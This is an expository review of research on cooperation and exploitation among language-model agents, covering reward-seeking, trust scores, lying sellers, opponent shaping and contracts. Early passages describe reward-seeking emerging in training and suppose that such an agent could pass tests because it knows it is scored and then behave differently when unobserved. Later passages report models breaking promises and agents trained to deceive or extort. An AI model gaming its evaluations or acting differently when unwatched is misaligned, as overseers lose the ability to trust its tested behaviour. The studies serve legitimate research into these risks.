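Suppose half of an agent's practice replies are friendly and earn 3 points on average, while the rest earn 2. The covariance between friendliness and reward is 0.25 and the average reward is 2.5, so the share of friendly replies rises by 0.25/2.5 = 0.1, from 50% to 60%. This happens even if friendliness has no effect on the score. In the paper's toy model, traits positively correlated with reward became more common and negatively correlated ones became rarer. A trait that appeared in none of the replies couldn't change.

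This could explain why Tennant and colleagues' deontological agent came to prefer cooperation in general during training, although defecting on a defector carried no penalty. Only defecting could break the agent's rule, so cooperation was associated with higher rewards.

It also shows why the choice of training partners matters. If every supplier in training is honest, paying unconditionally earns exactly as much as paying only honest suppliers, so the rewards give the agent no reason to learn the difference.

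More varied training might help, but not necessarily in the way developers hope. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. For example, if 100 training updates are spread evenly over ten games, a trick that works in only one game can be reinforced ten times, while a strategy that works in all ten can be reinforced 100 times.

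One such strategy is to look ahead and watch how the partner responds. Another is to work out what the grader rewards and do that, which researchers call reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* finds that, in a toy model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very rare. The evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that reward-seeking increased during reinforcement learning, but vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, couldn't reproduce the effect in the open model Olmo 3.

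A reward-seeking purchasing agent could pass tests in many unfamiliar games because it recognised that someone was scoring it. If it later believed that nobody was scoring it, it might treat suppliers differently.

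## Do AI agents act on evidence of bad faith?

AI agents often notice that a partner is acting in bad faith but fail to protect themselves. If a supplier has cheated in five of the last nine rounds, a purchasing agent can go wrong in three ways. It might miss the pattern, see it and pay in full anyway, or blame an honest courier for the missing goods. These failures need different remedies, since better detection won't help an agent that ignores what it detects.

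Bad faith may be common among AI partners. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told nine models which move they had publicly promised to make in a one-round game, then let them choose in private. On average, the models broke the promise in 56.6% of scenarios. The researchers had assigned the promises, so models might more often keep promises they chose themselves.

### Spotting a saboteur

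In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had the same five agents negotiate with each other twenty times. The agents represented a company, a transport department, a privacy group, a couriers' guild and an aviation safety body. They had to settle five issues, such as budget and location, with four options each, giving 1,024 possible deals. Each party had private scores for the options and a private minimum score, below which it was better off with no deal. The parties took turns proposing deals, and the first proposal to win four of the five votes, counting the proposer's own, became the agreement. If no proposal passed in fifteen rounds, the negotiation failed.

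The safety body was secretly a saboteur whose goal was to make every negotiation fail. In the main setting, two of the four honest parties were hard bargainers, instructed to hold out for more than their minimum, while the other two were flexible and more willing to settle. A second setting had one hard bargainer and three flexible parties. Every negotiation had at least seven deals that met all four honest parties' minimums, and the honest parties could pass any of these without the saboteur.

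The agents carried nothing from one negotiation to the next except a trust score between 0 and 1 for each other party, starting at 0.5. The researchers compared three ways of updating the scores:

- **Beta reputation system.** The model reports how much good and bad behaviour it saw, and a formula sets trust at (*r* + 1)/(*r* + *s* + 2), where *r* is the amount of good evidence and *s* the amount of bad. Three units of good evidence and one of bad give 0.67. Old evidence loses a tenth of its weight after each negotiation.
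- **Rubric.** The model scores each party on five measures, such as how often its vote sank a deal and how often its votes contradicted its stated priorities.
- **Free-form.** The model chooses its own criteria.

With the rubric and free-form methods, the new score is 70% the old score and 30% the latest judgement. The beta system is a simple method related to the Bayesian calculation for suppliers, but it estimates how reliable a party is without assuming fixed types such as "honest" and "opportunist".

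Sarker and colleagues counted an agent as having identified the saboteur if it trusted the saboteur less than it trusted any honest party. By the fifth negotiation in the main setting, agents did this in 82.5–100% of assessments, compared with the 25% expected if they ranked the others at random.

The best method depended on the model. Over the whole series, Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the saboteur about 98% of the time with its own criteria and 74–77% of the time with the rubric. Grok 4.1 Fast did best with the rubric, at 95–97%, compared with 75–89% with its own criteria. With the beta system, both models scored 89–95%, so it is the safest choice for a developer who doesn't know which method suits a model.

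These rates also depend on the saboteur's skill. With free-form scoring, honest agents identified a saboteur played by Gemini in 97–99% of assessments and one played by Grok in 89–96%. They might identify a saboteur less often if it were more capable or changed its tactics once the others distrusted it.

### Believing a lying seller

A dishonest supplier may lie about its costs as well as ship poor goods. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had AI buyers and sellers bargain over groceries such as a kilogram of rice. Each side's limit was the price it could get on the open market. For up to six rounds, both sides named a price and sent a message at the same time. Once the buyer's bid reached the seller's asking price, they traded midway between the two prices.

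In some games, one side knew both limits and the other knew only its own. GPT-5.2, acting as a judge with full information, rated the informed side's honesty and the uninformed side's credulity from 0 to 4. A credulity score of 0 means the uninformed side ignored the other side's claims, 2 means it weighed them critically, and 4 means it trusted them even against its own interest.

Across the five models, informed agents averaged 1.0–1.3 for honesty, where 1 means misleading but technically true. Uninformed agents averaged 2.2–2.7 for credulity, so they tended to believe more than they should have. They still took 58–70% of the gains from trade, although theory predicts that the informed side should take most of them. An uninformed buyer can open with a low bid because the seller's limit might be low, and the informed sellers tended to move towards that bid.

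According to one passage in the paper, credulity pushes prices against the uninformed side, but the paper's figures show the opposite. The credulity score measures how an agent responds to claims, which can differ from how much it concedes. A buyer that politely accepts the seller's story about rising costs but keeps bidding $1.30 may look credulous without being exploitable.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its profit as a seller. Trained sellers became less honest and raised prices by 35–47% of the available gains. In one version, the untrained buyer failed to enforce its own limit, and the average price rose above it. Believing the seller's lies can't explain this failure, because a buyer that knows it can get rice elsewhere for $2 shouldn't pay $2.10, whatever the seller's costs are.

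Trained buyers got much better prices, but they also became slightly more credulous when neither side knew the other's limit. Their credulity rose by only 0.11 points on the 0–4 scale, though the rise recurred in about ten training runs. Learning to bargain harder evidently didn't teach them to doubt what they were told. The agents also kept no memory of earlier bargains, so the study can't show whether a buyer would learn to distrust a seller that had lied to it.

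### A partner that changes midway

A supplier can also behave well for months and then start cheating. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) tested how models respond to this kind of change by switching the partner's strategy partway through repeated prisoner's dilemmas. When a cooperative partner began defecting, the models' cooperation fell at once by about 20%, then slowly rose again. If the partner keeps defecting, this rise means the agent is giving up its defence, although the paper describes it as the agent re-establishing "a balanced response".

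The paper reports that its best model adapted in 3.7 rounds, compared with 5.4 for ten human participants. But it defines adaptation as the number of rounds "to recover", so an agent that quickly forgave a cheat might count as adapting well. The introduction contains the opposite claim, that models adapt more slowly than people.

The reported payoffs are also inconsistent with the cooperation rate. The model reportedly averaged 4.01 points a round while cooperating in 66.8% of its moves after the switch. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that cooperates that often can average at most about 3.7. The two figures may cover different rounds, but the study is weak evidence that models notice betrayal quickly or respond to it well.

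### The trust-agreement gap

The agents in Sarker and colleagues' negotiations usually knew who the saboteur was, but this didn't reliably help them reach a deal. The table gives the percentage of negotiations that ended in agreement. The rows with real scores use the free-form method.

| | Gemini, two hard bargainers | Grok, two hard bargainers | Gemini, one hard bargainer | Grok, one hard bargainer |
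|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trust scores | 47.0 | 41.5 | 36.5 | 45.5 |
| Real scores only | 47.0 | 46.5 | 48.5 | 45.0 |
| Real scores and instructions | 47.0 | 53.5 | 52.5 | 68.5 |
| All scores fixed at 0.5, and instructions | 41.5 | 36.5 | 31.0 | 49.0 |
| Random scores and instructions | 46.5 | 46.5 | 33.5 | 55.5 |

Scores alone didn't significantly raise agreement with any scoring method. With both scores and instructions explaining what they meant and how to use them when proposing and voting, Grok's agreement rate was up to 23 percentage points higher than with no scores. Gemini's largest gain was 16 points, 12 of which came from scores alone, and it had no significant gain with two hard bargainers.

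The last two rows are controls. The first tests whether the instructions helped simply by encouraging agents to compromise. It kept the same instructions but fixed every score at 0.5, so no agent stood out. In three of the four cases, agreement was lower than with no scores. Because scores that never vary are unusual, the second control drew new ones at random before each negotiation. These scores contained no information about the saboteur and produced no significant gain.

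Random scores raised Grok's agreement with one hard bargainer by 10 points. That could be chance, but if it isn't, only 13 of the 23 points gained with real scores came from knowing whom to trust. The difference between real and random scores was significant in this case, so the information mattered.

Sarker and colleagues define the trust-agreement gap as

(best agreement rate the same model could reach with the same scores) − (actual agreement rate),

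where "best" covers every possible instruction. Nobody can try every instruction, but any instruction that helps shows that the gap is at least that large. The researchers therefore saved the scores that Grok had formed without instructions and gave them to copies of Grok that had instructions. With one hard bargainer and the beta system, agreement rose from 35.5% to 66.0%. Better use of the same information would thus have prevented at least 47% of the failures. With two hard bargainers the gains were 3.5 to 8 points, which could be chance.

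In about 90% of Gemini's failed negotiations with trust scores and two hard bargainers, someone proposed a deal that met every honest party's minimum, but one hard bargainer joined the saboteur in voting it down. For Grok the figure was up to 48%. These voters had usually identified the saboteur, but in only 0.8% of cases they noted in their reasoning that the saboteur's "no" made their own vote decisive. In the last round of one game, Gemini's vote was decisive because a deal could survive one rejection. Yet Gemini predicted that the distrusted party would reject the deal, "leading to the deal's failure regardless of my vote".

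Hard bargainers were told to hold out while a better offer seemed possible, so for them, rejecting an acceptable deal becomes a mistake when time runs out and everyone gets nothing. Instructions helped Grok's hard bargainers account for this. When they settled, they cited the saboteur's continued blocking 62% of the time with instructions and 35% without. Gemini ignored or set aside its trust scores in 74–94% of its deciding rejections.

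The gap may be smaller in other models. The researchers tested six models but concentrated on these two because two of the others, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-Mini, already reached agreement more than 94% of the time when they reasoned, and the models without reasoning often accepted deals below their minimum.

### Refusing once and giving in later

An agent may also act on its suspicions at first but give in under continued pressure. *CONSCIENTIA* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026) simulated a simplified New York in which 150 travellers tried to reach their destinations while 100 advertisers tried to talk them into passing billboards. Travellers couldn't see who was an advertiser. Both groups started as copies of the small model Qwen3-4B. The researchers trained both groups ten times on examples of desirable and undesirable behaviour and ran a new simulation after each round.

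The share of travellers that reached their destination rose from 46.0% to 57.3% in the best generation. In the safest generation, which was a different one, 70.7% of travellers still visited a billboard. Travellers refused more than 90% of the advertisers' suggestions to go to a billboard, but 84.6% of those that refused the first such suggestion ended up at one anyway.

Agents can refuse most requests and still fail often, because the advertisers could keep asking. If an agent has a 90% chance of refusing each request, independently of the others, it has a 65% chance of giving in to at least one of ten. Of the travellers that met one advertiser, 56.6% visited a billboard, compared with 94.8% of those that met several. A supplier could likewise ask the purchasing agent every week to pay before delivery until it agrees.

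These figures probably overstate the power of persuasion, because Sinha and colleagues counted any visit to a billboard as manipulation. Some travellers may have gone there without being persuaded, and a lost traveller has more time to meet advertisers. The judges that rated the travellers' reasoning also barely agreed on who had been manipulated. Still, a test that counts only immediate refusals would have missed most of the failures.

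### Punishing the wrong party

AI agents can distrust honest parties, especially those that bargain hard. With the rubric, Gemini ranked an honest party below the saboteur in about 10% of comparisons. Only 27–30% of its votes on proposals from parties it distrusted were on the saboteur's proposals, and most of the rest were on proposals from honest hard bargainers. In every other condition, at least 69% of such votes were on the saboteur's proposals.

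The likely reason is that a saboteur and a hard bargainer both reject many deals, and the rubric mainly measures rejections and failed proposals. The rubric also kept scores close together, with Gemini's trust in honest parties averaging only 0.15 higher than its trust in the saboteur, compared with nearly 0.5 when it chose its own criteria. When the models chose their own criteria, they gave at most 3.3% of the weight to obstruction and about three-quarters to consistency and willingness to compromise. A purchasing agent would have the same problem if it judged suppliers by how often they refused a discount.

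Agents can also correctly identify who is acting in bad faith but respond in the wrong way. When a deal met their minimum, agents accepted it 46–58% of the time if they trusted the proposer and 19–42% of the time if they didn't. But an agreement settled everyone's payoff, so the voter would have received the same points whoever proposed it. The saboteur wanted no deal, so an agent that rejected its acceptable offers was helping it.

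Suspicion can justify rejecting a good deal if it is a reason to expect a better offer from someone else. Otherwise, rejecting the deal because of who proposed it is acting on a grievance. The purchasing agent should refuse to pay a known cheat in advance, but it has little reason to refuse a good price from that cheat if it can inspect the goods before paying.

### Resilience or exploitation?

Some agents keep cooperating because they can't see enough of the past to notice a pattern. Liu and colleagues paired agents that saw two past rounds ("forgivers") with copies of the same model that saw eighty ("grudge-holders"). In the public goods game, one forgiver played with two grudge-holders. The points in the table follow from the contribution rates and the rules of the game.

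| Model | Short-memory agent contributed | Long-memory partners contributed | Contributions when all three had long memories | Short-memory agent's points a round | Each partner's points a round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 38% | 5% | 5% or 21% | 0.86 | 1.19 |
| Mistral-7B | 71% | 49% | 51% | 1.14 | 1.35 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 64% | 59% | 51% | 1.27 | 1.32 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 91% | 90% | 46% | 1.44 | 1.45 |

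(The paper gives two different figures for GPT-OSS-20B with long memories.)

Liu and colleagues describe the lone forgiver's persistence as resilience and call short memory "a robust functional forgiveness mechanism". That description fits Llama-4-Scout best. Its long-memory copies contributed about twice as often when one member of the group had a short memory, and every member earned nearly the maximum of 1.5 points. Contribution rates varied widely between the three runs, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

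For GPT-OSS-20B, "exploitation" is the better word. The short-memory agent could have guaranteed itself 1 point a round by keeping its point, but it earned 0.86. By either of the paper's figures, its contributions didn't make its partners contribute more. Mistral-7B is a less obvious case because its short-memory agent earned more than 1 point, but its partners contributed no more than they would have without it. The agent lost half a point with every contribution and apparently gained nothing from it later.

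A persistent agent is therefore resilient if its persistence improves its partner's behavior, and exploited if it doesn't and the agent ends up with less than it could have secured. In the two-player trust game, the short-memory copy of Llama-4-Scout cooperated in 32% of its moves, while its long-memory partner cooperated in 4%, compared with the 2% it would have shown with another long-memory copy. The short-memory agent averaged between 3.7 and 4.0 points a round, but defecting throughout would have guaranteed it 4.

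The cause may be forgetting. An agent loses little by cooperating for two rounds to test a doubtful partner, but if it remembers only two rounds, it forgets the result and can repeat the test for 500 rounds. These partners were copies of the same model with longer records, and none was trying to exploit anyone. A partner that knew about the short memory could probably have done more damage.

Moral language can also keep an agent cooperating with a partner that never reciprocates. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) presented the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game as business decisions, such as whether to report earnings truthfully to a partner or whether to violate users' privacy to beat a competitor. Nine models played against one opponent that always cooperated and another that always defected.

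Moral framing raised cooperation in every model. GPT-4o-mini's average rose from 33% to 76%, GPT-4o's from 20% to 68% and Qwen3-235B's from 0% to 8%. These averages give equal weight to two opponents, one cooperative and one that always defected. GPT-4o-mini must therefore have cooperated with the defector more than half the time, even if it always cooperated with the other opponent, and GPT-4o at least about 36% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet responded more to its opponent, whose behaviour was the best predictor of Claude's choices.

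Cooperating with a defector isn't necessarily gullible in these stories. A company that respects its users' privacy when its competitor doesn't is protecting users who have done nothing wrong. The contract story is closer to the purchasing agent's position because it affects only the two partners. Most models were most cooperative in that story, and a dishonest supplier could exploit this cooperation by describing every late payment as a broken promise.

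### Agents trained to look ahead

None of these studies tested agents trained for foresight, so they show only where such training might help or do harm. It seems most likely to help with near misses. The votes were simultaneous, so a hard bargainer had to reason prospectively, predicting the saboteur's "no" and working out what its own vote would then do. But instructions closed much of the gap for Grok and had almost no effect on Gemini, so the same training could also work on one model and fail on another.

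An agent can't correct a mistaken view of its partner by planning ahead. If it mistakes a hard bargainer for a saboteur, it will plan for sabotage, and if it believes a seller who lies about costs, it will calculate future profits from false figures. The profit-trained buyers got better prices but became more credulous, which is a reason to measure scepticism separately after any such training.

A habit of cooperating could look like foresight in Sarker and colleagues' negotiations. The saboteur gains only if there is no deal, so an agent that votes for everything defeats it without identifying it. GPT-5.4-Mini without reasoning reached agreement 99.5% of the time, but in about two-thirds of negotiations the deal gave at least one party less than its minimum. Liu and colleagues' forward-looking adapter might also score well because of a habit of cooperating.

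A fairer test would give the trained and untrained versions of a model the same saved trust scores, so that any difference in their votes came from how they used the evidence. It would also need a second kind of saboteur, one that profits from bad deals, so that voting for everything would no longer work.

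## Which training methods produce cooperation that resists exploitation?

Reinforcement learning can produce agents that cooperate with cooperators and protect themselves from defectors, but the result depends on the reward and the opponents used in training. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues showed how much the reward matters by training the same small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, in three ways.

### Three ways to reward an agent

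In Trust-and-Split, one of their games, two players divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. Each player gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message, and then both claim some coins at the same time. If their claims total more than ten, they split the coins in proportion to their claims.

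The players do best in the long run by telling the truth and letting whoever has the winning hand take all the coins, which earns each of them an average of 50 points a round. If both always claim all the coins, they average 27.5 each. A player that always claims all the coins averages at least that much against any opponent, so 27.5 is the security value.

| What the training rewarded | Points a round with a copy of itself | Points a round with an own-payoff agent |
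|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 27.5 | 27.5 each |
| Sum of both payoffs | 49.9 | agent 17.5, partner 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | agent 26.2, partner 30.0 |

Rewarding each agent for its own payoff produced defectors. They told the truth about their hands and then claimed every coin. Piche and colleagues got greedy agents in all three of their games, and with Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models were fairly cooperative at first but lost this tendency during training.

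Rewarding agents for the sum of both players' payoffs led them to cooperate almost perfectly with each other. But this reward counts the partner's points the same as the agent's own, so the agent has no reason to defend its share. These agents earned ten points less per round against greedy partners than they could have guaranteed themselves.

The third method, Advantage Alignment, produced agents that earned much of the gain from cooperating with each other and lost only 1.3 points a round to greedy partners.

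### How Advantage Alignment works

In reinforcement learning, a move's advantage is how much better things turned out after it than they usually do. Ordinary training makes a move more likely if its advantage is positive. Advantage Alignment uses this sum instead:

credit for round *t* = Aₜ + βγ · Bₜ · (γAₜ₋₁ + γ²Aₜ₋₂ + …)

Aₜ is the agent's advantage in round *t* and Bₜ is the partner's. The part in brackets measures how well the agent has done so far, with recent rounds counting most because the discount factor γ is below 1. The number β sets the strength of the added term, and setting it to zero gives ordinary training on the agent's own payoff.

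When things have gone well for the agent, the added term reinforces moves that benefit the partner, and when things have gone badly, it reinforces moves that hurt the partner.

Suppose the purchasing agent is choosing whether to pay in full. Paying has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +2 for the supplier, and withholding payment reverses both signs. Piche and colleagues set β to 0.5 and γ to 0.9 for the prisoner's dilemma. If there have been only two earlier weeks, and the agent's advantage was +2 in each, the bracket comes to 1.8 + 1.62 = 3.42. The added term for paying is then 0.5 × 0.9 × 2 × 3.42, or about 3.1.

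| | Credit for paying in full | Credit for withholding payment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −1 | +1 |
| Advantage Alignment, last two weeks went well | +2.1 | −2.1 |
| Advantage Alignment, last two weeks went badly | −4.1 | +4.1 |

Ordinary training teaches the agent to withhold payment regardless of what has happened, while Advantage Alignment teaches it to pay only suppliers that have treated it well.

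The added term is about the future, though it may look like a reward for grievances. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) derives it by assuming that the partner is also learning to maximise its own payoff. If the supplier ships good products and then gets paid in full, it learns that shipping good products is profitable. The agent's payment this week therefore influences what the supplier does in later weeks. The foresight is in the training rule, so the trained agent can follow the resulting policy without reasoning about the future.

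The bracket measures how well things went, whatever the cause, so the update would favour withholding payment even if a courier strike had ruined the last two weeks. Piche and colleagues reduced this problem by playing several games with the same random hands and comparing each result with the average of the others, so that an unlucky hand didn't count against the partner. Without this comparison, agents in Trust-and-Split averaged about 27 points a round, no better than greedy play.

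If β is set too high, an agent can earn credit by doing badly itself and then hurting its partner, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. The researchers therefore chose the lowest β that reliably moved agents away from greedy play.

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* extends the formula to larger groups by adding one such term for each partner.

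### Practising against earlier versions

In half the training games, Piche and colleagues had the agent play a stored earlier version of itself instead of the latest copy.

Training with earlier versions made the most difference in the item-splitting game, where two agents divide hats, books and balls without talking. Agents trained with them averaged 111.4 points a round, while those trained without them averaged 82.7, about the same as greedy play. The difference was small in the other two games. Agents trained with earlier versions but without the added term still became greedy in all three games.

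These comparisons used three training runs each and reported only the agents' average rewards, so they don't show whether practising against earlier versions made the agents harder to exploit.

### What the trained agents do

In the prisoner's dilemma, agents trained with Advantage Alignment played much like tit-for-tat. They cooperated with each other and with partners that always cooperated, and lost only the first round to partners that always defected.

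In the item-splitting game, two trained agents captured only about 61% of what there was to gain by cooperating. They averaged 109.8 points a round, about 86% of the possible 127.5. That percentage overstates their cooperation, because two agents that claim everything still get 82.5 each, or 65% of the maximum.

They did resist exploitation. Against a partner that always claimed everything, they earned 82.0 points, half a point below their security value. An agent that always shared earned only 68.3 against the same partner.

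The trained agents also took advantage of partners that always shared, earning 134 points to the partner's 102.7. Two agents that always shared would have earned 127.5 each. A far-sighted agent that cares only about its own payoff would do the same, but a company might not want its purchasing agent to treat generous suppliers this way.

Resisting exploitation also doesn't guarantee forgiveness. In one sample item-splitting game, the partner got greedy in round two, and the trained agent retaliated in rounds three and four before cooperating again. In the samples from the other two games, the agent also resumed cooperating after its partner did. But Piche and colleagues don't report how often the agent resumed cooperating, and none of their games reverses a player's move by accident. If these agents play tit-for-tat, a single accidental defection could start a long run of retaliation between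 two of them.

The researchers also tried telling the untrained model to play tit-for-tat, which takes much less compute than training. This worked in the prisoner's dilemma but didn't produce robust cooperation in the two splitting games, where the model has to work out what counts as cooperating.

### How reliable is the training?

Piche and colleagues ran the training eight times for each game, with different random starting points. Six of the eight runs succeeded in each splitting game. In the prisoner's dilemma, one run was unstable. The failed runs developed numerical errors and began producing badly formatted answers.

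The method may also have trouble escaping mutual defection. Duque and colleagues proved that the added term has no effect on agents already in equilibrium. This keeps good equilibria stable, but mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so the term can't push agents out of it.

The method didn't transfer easily to Olmo 3, another open model of about the same size. When Piche and colleagues used the same settings on it, all three runs broke down after roughly 400 training steps. They hadn't adjusted the settings for Olmo 3, so better settings might have worked.

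Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) also had trouble with the original version of Advantage Alignment, which was for small neural networks. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, they tried to reproduce each method's earlier results before including it in a tournament, and they excluded Advantage Alignment because it failed this check. This is a reason to want an independent replication of the results with language models, though it doesn't contradict them.

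### Training an exploiter

Testing an agent against fixed defectors can miss weaknesses that a more inventive partner would find. A harder test is to freeze the agent and train a new one to earn as much as possible against it.

Piche and colleagues first trained a new agent against two ready-made models in Trust-and-Split. The agent began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B after about 50 training steps and GPT-5 nano after about 150. One of its tricks was to claim that scissors beat rock and that it therefore deserved the coins, which both models accepted. GPT-OSS-120B used its reasoning for arithmetic and didn't consider that its partner might be lying.

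The researchers repeated the GPT-OSS-120B experiment three times but ran the GPT-5 nano one only once because of its cost. They also set both models to low reasoning effort, and a model that thought for longer might have caught the lie.

Across eight runs, new agents trained against frozen Advantage Alignment agents learned to cooperate. This is the best evidence that the method resists exploitation, because the new agents were free to look for weaknesses and cooperating earned the most reward of any strategy they found.

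Another learner might still find a better way to exploit the agent. The researchers report about 12 hours of computing for each run against an Advantage Alignment agent and 56 hours for each run against GPT-OSS-120B. The difference may be because the larger model is slower to run, but a longer search could also find more tricks. The learners were trying to earn points for themselves, so the test doesn't cover a partner willing to lose points to hurt the agent.

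Lee and colleagues also used exploiters during training. They developed a rule for updating an agent's strategy after each match. They then trained an exploiter against the rule, added it to the pool of opponents, and continued training the rule. After six rounds, the rule's exploitability had fallen from 0.376 to 0.144 in matching pennies, a game in which one player wins a point and the other loses one. The exploiter's gain in that game is always the agent's loss. This isn't true in the prisoner's dilemma, so the improvement might not carry over.

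### Agents that shape how their partners learn

Advantage Alignment is a form of opponent shaping, in which an agent chooses moves partly for their effect on what its partner learns. The agent can teach its partner to cooperate, or to accept being cheated.

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, showed both with Gemma-2-2B. They paired two copies in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. One, an ordinary learner, updated its weights after every 20-round game to earn more points. The other, the shaper, updated only after five such games, so it could learn how its own moves affected the learner's updates.

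Two ordinary learners ended up defecting on each other, and each earned 1 point a round. The shaper earned 3.96 points a round against an ordinary learner, which earned 0.10. The shaper cut back its cooperation, then held it at a level that kept the learner cooperating, then reduced it again. By the end, the learner was cooperating with a partner that almost always defected, though it could have earned ten times as much by defecting too.

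Shaping helped both players in the stag hunt, where hunting a stag together earns the most points but hunting a hare is safer. Two ordinary learners averaged 1.30 points each, while a shaper and a learner averaged 3.96 each. The researchers also got mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma by giving the shaper a bonus for it. When they instead rewarded the shaper for the sum of both payoffs, it cooperated while its partner defected. Piche and colleagues found the same weakness in agents trained on summed payoffs.

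In the prisoner's dilemma, agents using the rule that Lee and colleagues developed cooperated with copies of themselves in 93% of rounds. Against an ordinary learner, they ended up cooperating in 16% of rounds while the learner cooperated in 93%. When the researchers replayed the games with the agent using its final strategy from the start, the learner cooperated in only 14% of rounds. The learner's earlier cooperation therefore depended on how the agent's strategy changed over the course of the games.

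These results matter for a purchasing agent whose developers keep retraining it on its recent deals, because a supplier could use those deals to train it to accept worse ones. The Advantage Alignment agents that Piche and colleagues tested were frozen, so nobody could exploit them this way, but a frozen agent can adapt only to what it sees in its current record.

### Can varied partners replace a special reward?

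In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) got agents to cooperate by changing their training partners, while still using ordinary training that rewards each agent for its own payoff. The agents were small networks, not language models, and played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple opponents with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round.

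The agents had to work out which kind of partner they had from its moves. They learned to cooperate with each other, but when the researchers removed the simple opponents or told the agents who they were playing, the agents learned to defect.

Piche and colleagues also used a pool of partners, but agents trained on their own payoff still learned to defect. The pool contained only earlier versions of the same agent, which may have been too similar for the agent to benefit from identifying its partner. The studies also used different games and models, so we can't tell from comparing them how varied an agent's partners need to be.

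Weis and colleagues broke the process into steps to explain why variety helped. They first trained an agent against the simple opponents alone, and it learned to identify each one during a game and play the best reply. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it, which learned extortion: it cooperated just enough that the frozen agent did best by continuing to cooperate, while taking most of the gains for itself. When two extortionists trained against each other, each pressured the other to cooperate more, and they ended up cooperating.

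In the middle step, the frozen agent's foresight made it exploitable, because it predicted its partner well and chose the best reply. A supplier can exploit a far-sighted agent in the same way by shipping poor goods every other week and threatening to end cooperation over any missed payment. An agent that only chooses the best reply to its partner's current strategy lets the partner set the terms of their cooperation.

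### Contracts, mediators and reputation

An agent relies less on its own disposition for protection if an outside mechanism makes cheating unprofitable. Suppose the purchasing agent and its supplier sign a contract under which anyone who defects on a cooperator pays 3 points in compensation. A supplier that cheats a cooperating agent now earns 5 − 3 = 2 points instead of the 3 it would earn by being honest. The cheated agent gets 0 + 3 = 3. Cooperating is then the best move whatever the other side does, so even a gullible agent is safe. But someone has to verify what the supplier shipped and enforce the compensation.

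*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several such supports using six agents built on commercial and open models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The agents played the prisoner's dilemma and three other social dilemmas in every combination. In one version, they proposed contracts and voted on them. In another, they voted on a mediator, a program that would choose moves for any player that handed over its decision. In the repeated version, there was an 80% chance of another round against the same partner. In the reputation version, agents changed partners each round but could see a new partner's recent moves.

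In the table, 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switched to higher-scoring models.

| Support | All six agents equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including the records of past partners | 23% | not tested |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 32% | not tested |
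| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Competition between models nearly eliminated cooperation unless the agents had repeated interactions, mediators or contracts. With any of these, competition made cooperation almost universal, because agents that defected earned less and lost users. However, none of the six agents had been trained to exploit others, so the last column may overstate cooperation in a market that includes exploiters.

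Agents can also use contracts to exploit each other. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 114% of the full-cooperation payoff, which is possible only at other agents' expense. Claude averaged 56%, with a wide margin of error, and the researchers describe it as sometimes overly nice. A purchasing agent therefore still has to judge whether a contract is fair before signing it.

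Reputation was surprisingly bad at producing cooperation. Agents often said they were unsure what their partners intended, and they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. Giving them more information about past partners seemed to make the results worse.

Gossip may work better than a bare record. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin et al., 2026) studies a game in which one agent can pay a cost *c* to give another a larger benefit *b*. The two never meet again, so the recipient can't return the favour. After each round, the recipient posts a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism.

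Donors and recipients swap roles each round, so an agent that gives in one round may receive in the next. If others help only agents with a clean record, an agent that gives loses *c* points now and gains *b* points one round later. Giving is worthwhile when γ*b* is at least *c*, so the discount factor γ must be at least *c*/*b*. If the donor loses 1 point and the recipient gains 4, a discount factor of 0.25 is enough.

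Across eight language models, gossip increased cooperation, and agents gradually stopped helping persistent defectors. They also coped with false gossip by checking it against their own experience. The study used different games and prompts from *CoopEval*, so it doesn't show that gossip would have raised the scores there. Still, a buyer often can't tell retaliation from cheating by looking at a list of moves, and a message explaining why a supplier withheld goods could help.

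### Deterrence without vengefulness

Advantage Alignment teaches agents to punish, and developers may worry that the agents also learn spite. An agent can punish a cheat to discourage further cheating, or because it wants the cheat to suffer. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* calls the second motive vengefulness and treats it as a form of spite. A vengeful agent might keep punishing when this deters nobody, and it would be less averse to destructive conflict because it valued the other side's losses.

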